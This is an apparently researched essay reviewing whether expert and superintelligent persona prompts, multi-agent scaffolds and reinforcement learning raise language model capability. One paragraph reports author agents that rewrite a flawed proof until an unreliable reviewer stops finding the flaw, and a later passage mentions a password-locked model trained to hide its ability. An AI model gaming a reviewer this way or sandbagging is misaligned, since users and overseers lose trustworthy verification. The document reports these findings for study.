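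Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel investigations, the compulsory reviews and the tools, but their result doesn't show how much these contributed and how much came from extra computation. Epoch normally limits the number of tokens a model may use on each problem, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work for up to 48 hours. It also had its own tools and could call Deep Think. A fair comparison would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tools and number of tokens, let it make many separate attempts, and count the problems it solved.

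Some of the co-mathematician's successes on Google's internal test seem to come from its tools. On one tiling problem, it turned the question into a logic puzzle and solved it with existing software, while Gemini alone attempted a much harder theoretical solution.

Later single models have scored above 48%, so an elaborate group built from one generation of models may do no more than a single model of the next. The scores aren't directly comparable, though, because Epoch found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

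Zheng and colleagues also report that when a reviewer is unreliable, an author agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewer can no longer find the flaw. In other cases, the author and the reviewer never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. The first failure is relatively rare but especially troublesome, because the finished proof appears to have passed inspection.

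### Voices inside one model's reasoning

Some researchers think models trained to reason have started holding discussions without anyone asking them to. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined how DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models, worked through 8,262 problems. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count the distinct perspectives in each text and describe their personalities. In R1's work on one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a disagreeable but conscientious verifier. Both reasoning models asked themselves questions and shifted perspective much more often than comparable models not trained to reason, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for text length.

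They also tested whether the conversational style improves answers. In a small model trained on R1's output, they found an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" When they turned it up, accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, then rewarded them for correct answers. After 40 steps of this reinforcement learning, a Qwen model trained first on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for one trained first on monologues.

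These experiments make it likely that something in the conversational style helps, but they are weaker evidence that several characters are present. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but one person checking a sum might say the same. Turning up the surprise feature also added almost six explicit checks per answer, which could explain much of the improvement. A useful control for the training experiment would be a monologue in which one speaker doubts and corrects himself as often as the people in the dialogues do.

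The voice-counting method has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues checked it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But those debates had two to eight speakers, so the check doesn't show that the method would find only one voice in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

Reading the text as a discussion also assumes that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that much of the work on written reasoning relies on this assumption, and *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarizes evidence that such text often isn't a faithful record. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Either way, a single network wrote the whole text, as in Solo Performance Prompting.

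### Crediting the group or its members

If Solo Performance Prompting gets better answers than the usual assistant, the improvement comes from the network itself, because no outside program chose or combined anything. The panel is therefore an elaborate persona prompt that also makes the model write more.

Debate uses a simple program that mostly copies text from one model call to another. When a vote among ordinary samples does as well with the same number of tokens, the most accurate description is that the network can solve these problems given that many tokens. Debate deserves credit only for any improvement over the vote.

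The co-mathematician is a clearer case of a system more capable than its members. Many of its agents are Gemini 3.1 Pro with different instructions. The project coordinator gives the final answer, but that answer may depend on a literature search, a program that ran on other machines and a proof from Deep Think. Harding and Sharadin's convention of counting an elaborate scaffold as a new model suits this system.

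Sometimes the user is also part of the system. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the co-mathematician an open problem in group theory, and it produced a proof that one of its reviewers rejected. Lackenby read the rejected proof, admired its strategy and saw how to fill the gap the reviewer had found. The co-mathematician then wrote a complete proof, which he corrected and extended.

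## Experiments with expert, genius and superintelligent personas

The simplest way to test a persona prompt is to give a model the same questions with and without a description of an expert, and compare the scores. Studies from 2023 often reported large gains, but studies of later models have mostly found small gains, no difference or losses. If a model's capability is defined as what it can do with the best possible prompt, no persona can exceed it. Under that definition, these experiments measure how far a model's usual score falls below what it could get with a better-chosen character.

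### Early gains

The studies from 2023 and 2024 are outdated, since nobody would choose the models they tested for difficult work today. But they reported the largest gains and suggested most of the explanations.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of expert. Experts in the question's exact subject did best, followed by experts in neighboring subjects and then experts in unrelated ones. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities Vicuna gave the letters A to D straight after the question. The model wrote no reasoning before answering, so longer answers can't explain the differences. The expert persona didn't help much where Vicuna lacked the skill. In high school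 macroeconomics, for example, the macroeconomics expert scored close to random guessing.

Salewski and colleagues compared the experts with neutral characters such as "student" and "average person", but not with the model answering as itself. Where the experts scored higher, the results therefore don't show whether the expert personas improved the model's performance or the neutral ones worsened it.

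A study of ChatGPT a few months later did include that control. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as an excellent math teacher. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, picked the most convincing one, and placed it before every question. Scores rose on ten of twelve reasoning tests and barely changed on the other two. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several names.

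They also tried eight different roles on two of the mathematics tests:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| No role | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

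The personas rank roughly as one would expect, but the farmer's results cast doubt on expertise as the explanation for the gains. The farmer persona did almost as well as the mathematician, and on AQuA it beat the model without a role by more than six points. The teacher also beat the mathematician, who would presumably know more mathematics but have less reason to explain it.

Kong and colleagues concluded that the role works as an implicit instruction to reason step by step, and their results support this. On three of the twelve tests, ChatGPT didn't write out its reasoning unless something prompted it to. The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on those three tests, compared with about 3 points on the nine where ChatGPT already showed its working.

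Small changes in wording also affected the score. The model scored 63.8% on AQuA when the teacher's opening reply ended with "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" and 61.4% without that sentence.

### The Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested 60 encouraging messages on Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. They built the messages from parts such as "You are highly intelligent", "You are a professor of mathematics" and "This will be fun!" The questions came from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, in batches of 10, 25, 50 and 100.

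When the models had to answer without written steps, the messages made very little difference. Under each of the 60 messages, Mistral got one question right out of ten and two out of twenty-five. Written steps had a much larger effect, raising the larger Llama model's score on the batch of 100 from 18% to 63% without any message. With both written steps and a message, its score was between 62% and 70%. The researchers looked for a pattern across models and concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

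Battle and Gollapudi then had each model write and select its own prompts. For one batch of 50 questions, the larger Llama model's best prompt addressed it as the commander of a ship in trouble and began its answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They remarked that the model seemed to get better at math when it expressed an affinity for Star Trek.

Their table of scores gives less reason to believe this. The Star Trek prompt got 66% on the questions used to find it but only 52% on the 50 evaluation questions, where the same model with no message scored 60%. The best handwritten message got 68% on the evaluation questions, where it came first among 60, but only 44% on the questions used to find the Star Trek prompt. Either prompt would look remarkable if judged only on the questions where it did best. With 50 questions, a gap of 8 points is only four answers, so the results also don't show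 that the Star Trek prompt hurts performance.

### Large tests with a control

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* and later extended it to models from 2024. They gave nine open models 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects and assigned the models 162 roles, including lawyer, mother, software engineer and AI assistant. The control prompt contained only the question. No role did significantly better than the control. Most made no measurable difference, and some lowered the score.

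The model answered legal questions better as a lawyer than as a doctor, for instance, but across all subjects, matching the role to the subject raised scores by only about 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer.

For a given question, at least one role often led to the right answer. Picking the best role each time would have raised the scores considerably, but that requires knowing the answers. Chance alone could also produce such roles, since if each of 162 roles had an independent 1% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one would do so about 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the best role from the question alone, but most of their methods barely beat a random choice, and on the largest Qwen model they did worse than random.

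In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed the behavior of all seven models more than the paraphrases did, so their effect doesn't come only from the change in wording. But the greater variation may mean lower scores as easily as higher ones.

### Experiments since 2025

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that being polite to a model sometimes improved its answers and sometimes made them worse, and that it was hard to predict which. A persona study that compares two wordings on a few questions can easily pick up this kind of effect.

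In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) first reviewed 21 earlier papers. Fifteen had used only OpenAI models, and several, including the study of Vicuna, had not tested the model without a persona for comparison. The team then tested nine open models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions. Expert personas improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. When another model wrote a fitting expert description for each question, Llama improved on up to 37% of tasks and never did significantly worse. Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks when it played very specialized experts, and better on half as many.

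Adding irrelevant details to the prompt, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Since these details have no bearing on the task, some of the apparent effect of a character must come from the extra sentence itself. The countermeasures tested worked only for the largest and most capable models.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description and to 66.3% with a long one. Personas helped more on open-ended tasks that another model graded out of ten, raising the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, although they lowered it by 0.65 for programming. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains largely to format and tone, which affect a grader's opinion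 but not a multiple-choice score.

In one of their examples, the model did worse with a persona, the opposite of what happened in the supersmart anecdote. Asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics persona, it claimed that nine combinations add up to less than 3, when only one does. Like the 2020 anecdote, this is a single example and therefore weak evidence.

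Some recent studies still report gains. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) found that combining a role with step-by-step reasoning improved results across tasks and model sizes. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the effect depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points with every persona, and the professor persona worked best. Personas lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B. One model that scored 93.2% without a persona lost five or six points with every persona. In frontier models, the choice of persona changed scores by at most 0.8 points.

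The professor persona beat the least useful one by 4.7 points, so most of Llama 3.1 8B's gain came from having any persona at all. The study suggests that the persona made the model answer more carefully without giving it new knowledge of Igbo culture.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews this literature, including a 2025 evaluation by Basil and colleagues, and describes persona effects on accuracy as often small, uneven and hard to predict. The paper also tests for other effects, such as whether an expert persona makes an answer deeper or adds unsupported specific claims about the real world. A model told to sound experienced could easily give a deeper answer that also contains such claims.

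### Reasoning models

Personas have been tested much less on models that reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues included two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 in their tests. Personas raised these models' scores for reasoning, programming and science, but the choice of persona didn't matter. A humanities expert helped with programming about as much as a programming expert did. Hu and colleagues think any long, structured prompt triggered the kind of reasoning the models had learned from R1.

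That explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments didn't include an equally long prompt without a persona. Small models that imitate R1's reasoning may also react differently from large ones trained by reinforcement learning. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* leaves open whether role prompts still help models that have learned to reason this way.

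### Superintelligent and extreme-IQ prompts

There appears to be no published benchmark test of a prompt that calls the model superintelligent or gives it an enormous IQ. The experiments cover experts, professors, children and farmers, all far less capable than the characters Karpathy and Nardo warn about. The closest prompt is Battle and Gollapudi's "You are highly intelligent", which made no difference to Mistral's score on the small batches without written steps. Because that prompt makes only a modest claim about intelligence and was tested on a weak model with easy problems, the result is almost no evidence about the effect of claiming an IQ of 9000.

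Results for expert personas don't settle how well a model would perform as a superintelligent character. It could fail because it imitates bad fiction, as Nardo predicts, or do better if the label led it to check its work more often. The label could also make no difference to performance because it affects only the style of the answers. This last outcome seems the most likely with a current assistant, because even personas with relevant expertise change performance so little.

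### Prompts that imply a weak author

Researchers have had less trouble making models perform worse. OpenAI reported in 2021 that Codex, its code-writing model, produced worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. The bugs were evidence of a poor programmer, although nobody had told Codex to act as one. The mistakes that Sinha and colleagues inserted into a model's earlier answers were similar evidence.

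Prompts that explicitly describe a less capable character also lower a model's performance. ChatGPT scored lower when given the role of a careless student or a math rookie than when given no role. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, replacing "expert" with "amateur" in the prompts lowered accuracy, as did removing "expert".

Salewski and colleagues found a larger effect when models posed as children. They had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car as people of different ages, and a separate program matched photographs to the descriptions. It identified about 4% of the cars correctly from the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% from the 20-year-old's. They also had Vicuna choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Its winnings rose as its pretended age rose from 2 to 20, but age made no significant difference from 20 to 60.

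A persona can lower a model's score for reasons other than simulated ignorance. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) found that one model did significantly worse on science questions when told it had been drinking alcohol, but acknowledges that a reminder to follow the required answer format might reduce the effect. A drunk character may know the answer and still fail to give it in a form that the scoring program accepts. The test also had only 100 questions per condition. Personas that imply no lack of skill can lower scores too. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), instructions to adopt a certain personality lowered accuracy on easy science questions in all six cases tested, by 1.95 to 5.65 points in two small models.

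### Why lowering a score is easier than raising it

A model told to play a toddler can get questions wrong on purpose, however much it knows. If it is told to play a genius, it still has to be able to find the right answer or proof itself, because the instruction doesn't supply one.

The difference is larger on problems with several steps. A character who gets 99% of steps right will solve a ten-step problem about 90% of the time. Lowering the accuracy per step to 90% reduces the success rate to 35%, while raising it to 100% adds only 10 points.

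How much a persona can help also depends on which character the model plays by default. In the earlier example of persona prompts, careful writers got a question right 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. Suppose a base model writes like a careful writer 25% of the time and a post-trained assistant does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that an expert prompt always produces a careful writer and a novice prompt always produces a careless one.

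| | Usual score | With expert prompt | With novice prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.5% | 90% | 20% |
| Assistant | 86.5% | 90% | 20% |

In this invented example, the expert prompt adds 52.5 points to the base model's score but only 3.5 to the assistant's. The novice prompt lowers the base model's score by 17.5 points and the assistant's by 66.5. Both models have the same best score, and post-training has moved the assistant's usual score close to it. If post-training works this way in practice, real assistants would also lose much more from a novice prompt than they gain from an expert one.

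### A skill estimate inside a chess model

In a language model, researchers can only infer from the output that the network has a better answer than the one its persona gives. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found more direct evidence in a network trained to predict the next character in written records of real chess games, without being given the rules. The network's internal activity contained a representation of the board and an estimate of how skilled the players were.

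Estimating a chess player's skill helps a network predict the next move. If White has already given away a knight for nothing, a strong move is less likely to come next, and a network that accounts for this will have a lower prediction loss. It will also play badly when someone asks it to continue White's game, because it is predicting a bad player's moves.

Karvonen changed this estimate from the inside. The method takes the network's average activity on one group of games and subtracts its average activity on a contrasting group, which gives a direction associated with skill:

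$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{h}_{\text{weak}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activity during play makes the network behave as though it were predicting a stronger player. This increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

One direction can't contain the right move for thousands of different positions, so the network must have worked out those moves itself. Like the password in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, the skill direction brought out an ability the network already had. But this network usually played worse than it could because it was imitating people faithfully, not because anyone had deliberately trained it to hide its ability.

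The result is good evidence that an imitator can have ability it doesn't use, at least in chess. It's weaker evidence about characters better than anyone in the training data. The direction came from the difference between stronger and weaker human players, so the improvement may only have made the network play like the stronger ones. The figure of 2.6 is the largest gain Karvonen found. Today's assistants may also have much less unused ability than a chess network, because they have had a lot of training that rewards correct answers, while a chess network has no post-training that rewards winning.

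### Why persona gains shrank

Written reasoning accounts for the largest of the early gains. Role-play prompts added 41 points to ChatGPT's score where it would otherwise have answered without showing its working, but only 3 where it would have shown its working anyway. Later assistants show their working on most hard problems without being prompted, so a teacher persona now adds little. Written reasoning also explains why police officer and farmer personas helped. It can't explain Vicuna's results, because every persona in that experiment answered with a single letter.

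Those results fit the idea that a persona makes the model imitate a more competent source, as does the drop when "amateur" replaces "expert". But the effect is small in large controlled tests, and the idea doesn't predict that expert personas would lower MMLU scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions and recall facts less well. As support, they note that models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU. Longer descriptions also lowered accuracy more than short ones, which is consistent with their explanation, but neither finding shows what happens inside the network.

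Chance effects of prompt wording explain much of the rest. The Star Trek prompt scored 14 points lower on new questions, adding one cheerful sentence raised the AQuA score by 2.4 points, and a persona's favorite color could matter more than its profession. Such effects exaggerate the gains in studies that report the best of many prompts, but they wouldn't produce the consistent losses seen with careless-student and amateur personas.

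If post-training already selects a competent character, expert personas should help weaker or less trained models most and the best models hardly at all, while low-skill personas should still hurt performance. Llama 3.1 8B's large gain on questions about Igbo culture and the tiny differences among frontier models fit this explanation. But a ceiling effect would produce much the same pattern, because a model that scores 93% without a persona can gain at most 7 points, whatever its default character.

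The account also assumes that expert personas used to help base models a lot, but there is little evidence for that. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test on GPT-3, the "masterful" translator prompt did no better than a bare template naming the two languages. The 2023 studies that found large gains used chat models, which had already had some post-training. None of these studies ran the same persona prompts on a base model and on successive assistants built from it, so the role of post-training remains a reasonable inference. On present evidence, the extra written steps probably explain most of the shrinkage, and better default characters and more careful experiments probably explain much of the rest.

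### Controls for a decisive test

Researchers would need prompts that differ only in the skill they claim to test whether a superintelligent persona brings out ability that the model doesn't use as an assistant. One series could describe a beginner, an average person, a leading expert and a superintelligence, and a second could claim IQs of 100, 120, 160, 200 and 9000. The comparison should include the model with no persona and with a farmer persona described in the same number of words. It should also include a prompt that only tells the model to work carefully and check its result, which would show whether the persona adds anything beyond that instruction.

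Each prompt would need a few dozen paraphrases, written before anyone sees the scores. Every condition should use the same number of tokens for reasoning, as in the comparison between the accountant and the assistant. Refusals and badly formatted answers need a separate count because they are weak evidence about skill.

The test problems should be new, numerous, checkable by a program, and hard enough that the default assistant gets only about half of them right. If two prompts score around 60% and their true difference is 2 percentage points, a test that uses separate questions for each prompt needs about 9,400 answers per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 2,000 questions are enough if both prompts get the same ones and exactly one prompt produces the right answer on a tenth of them. A test with 100 questions is very unlikely to detect a difference this small.

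The next step is to give the same prompts to a base model, the assistant built from it, and a version trained further to reason. If the expert persona improves the base model's scores but not the assistant's, post-training has probably already selected a good character. If scores rise as the persona's stated IQ increases to 160 but collapse at 9000, Karpathy's hunch was right. If scores keep rising when the persona is described as more capable than any real person, with the amount of reasoning held fixed, that would be the first good evidence that asking for a superintelligence gets something that asking for an expert does not.

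## Characters trained by reinforcement learning

A persona prompt can only draw on abilities the network already has, but further training changes the network. One kind of further training, called training on verifiable rewards, is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with automated tests. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models trained this way on a large scale.

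The network makes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, each attempt then gets a score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The developers adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

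Reinforcement learning on checked answers penalizes a network for the common human mistakes that imitation training teaches it to repeat. It also gives full reward to any proof the checker accepts, even one that no human author would have written. The target therefore no longer depends on the skill of the people who wrote the training text. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

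Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the computing limit, because Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bounds don't depend on how a network was trained. It can bring the network closer to that limit and teach it to write longer reasoning, which uses more forward passes. Strictly speaking, the result is a new network with its own best score. Its characters may outperform the base model at its best, but they can't outperform the new network.

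In practice, the training text can still hold the network back, because the network is rewarded only for what it writes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the network learns nothing from the problem. If the network solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so it would almost never produce a proof without what it learned from human text.

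### Pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a network new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Most measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

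| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

The trained model is far better when the user wants only one answer. With enough attempts, the base model solves more problems, but the user needs some way to recognize the right answer.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by making $n$ attempts at a problem, counting the $c$ that are right, and calculating

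$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ include a right one. With two right answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

### The case that training only adds reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

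| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a contest for American high school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

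Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one to four of the six. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

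Yue and colleagues don't claim that a base model's abilities are a permanent limit. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the learning model's score however many attempts it was allowed. They leave open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake its base model, and think that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

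### Replies

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addressed lucky guesses by counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-weight Qwen model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the same trained model on AIME when only the answer counted. The two results are compatible if many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning, but that explanation doesn't account for the programming results.

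The best-known evidence for training longer comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged reinforcement learning reportedly expanded the set of problems a model could solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested 20 trained models, including the later ProRL v2, on physics and mathematics. Their starting models had already learned to reason at length, unlike most of those in Yue and colleagues' study. Yang divided each model's gain into finishing more often before running out of tokens, being right more often once it finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, the last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

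When ProRL v2 was tested at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain in physics came from finishing within that limit. More generally, Yang took problems on which training had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and gave the untrained models about 64,000. Their score rose from 44% to 80%, higher than the 68% that the trained models had reached under the short limit. On 144 physics problems, only the trained models succeeded, but just 3.5% of these successes held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Yang's main set of physics problems left out those that another untrained model never solved, which limits how much new ability the test could detect, though a second set without this restriction also showed little. ProRL's gains might also be in subjects that Yang didn't test.

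Cai and colleagues did get a clear improvement at large $k$. They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Since the teacher supplied solutions that the models couldn't find, this result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find such solutions unaided.

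### When reliability becomes a new ability

The distinction between the two sides is less sharp for long problems, where small errors add up. A network that gets 60% of steps right will almost certainly fail a 30-step problem in all 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed on the long one more than a fifth of the time. In practice, it can now solve a problem that it couldn't before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

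*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple skills until the network can combine them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that training may add new behavior near the limit of what the network can already do. On tasks far beyond that limit, the network has no successes to learn from.

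Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score while changing few of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model until its score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, substituting the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

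The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". Making the untrained model begin with the same word raised its score to 13.2% and produced about a third of the full gain. The word worked much like a very short persona prompt. The rest of the gain depended on choices later in the solution, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it.

The evidence suggests that most of the gain in small and medium-sized open models comes from reliability. Companies don't publish the same comparisons for their largest models, which have had far more reinforcement learning, so the question remains open for those models. Even if all of the gain comes from reliability, a model can still surpass the people whose text it learned from, because people don't make 256 attempts at every problem and keep the best one.

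### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics test the training-text limit more directly, because nobody has written the answers down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them in August 2026 as the most interesting and difficult of those still open. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

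Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, Astra brought its total to five. It disproved one problem in all six attempts, but solved two others in only one attempt in three. Getting those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

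*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. A solution to one of these 17 problems counts toward a model's score only if Epoch obtained it in its own fixed-budget run.

Epoch's results are well verified. The models had no internet access, their training data ended before anyone had published a solution, and an independent program checked the proofs. The main remaining risk is that a Lean statement doesn't match the original problem. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model may find a proof but be unable to formalize it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, its proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

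Company announcements warrant more caution, even when they come with Lean proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had solved ten open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Lean had accepted the proofs but that none had been peer reviewed, so mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the problems and judge whether the results mattered. Less than a year earlier, an OpenAI executive had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems but did not say how many, how much the failures cost or how much human guidance it had. A checked proof shows that the system found a solution, but nobody can tell how often it would find another without those details.

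These results show that an AI system can prove more about a subject than human authors know. They don't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, because Epoch's agent could also run programs, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch compared models and budgets but didn't test persona prompts, so nobody knows whether Astra would have solved more problems if Epoch had told it that it was a superintelligence.

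### The persona selection model

It is unclear whether "character" is still a good description of an assistant that training has made better at mathematics than the people it learned from. Marks and colleagues think it mostly is. According to their persona selection model, a network learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what an AI product will do by asking what sort of person the Assistant is.

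Some assistants have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", which no helpful expert would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was simulating a competent character but couldn't count the letters correctly, which is a version of the computing limit.

Their model works best if post-training mainly brings out abilities that the network already has, and they consider the evidence for this mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

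On the rival view, heavy reinforcement learning builds problem-solving mechanisms that don't belong to any character, and the Assistant's personality is a layer on top of them. Programs like AlphaGo Zero show that this is possible, because they pursue goals skillfully without having learned from text about people. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make their account less accurate, although they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

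An intermediate possibility is that training teaches the network to switch to whichever character earns the most reward. Each reply would still sound like some character, but no single character would explain the system's behavior.

Their own observations don't show which of these views is right. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued them as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. This suggests that post-training had mostly shaped what the Assistant writes. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip, it favored the outcome that would give the Assistant a pleasant task, which the base model didn't do. Something about the Assistant had therefore influenced text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Neither observation concerns problem-solving ability.

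### Whether the assistant is the most capable character

If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant is probably the network's most capable character at tasks that developers trained it on, because the training rewarded the Assistant's answers. It may not be the best at tasks whose results developers can't easily check, such as writing a short story or a business strategy. The network may have learned from its training text to simulate a novelist or a negotiator who is better at these, so a persona prompt could still be useful for them.

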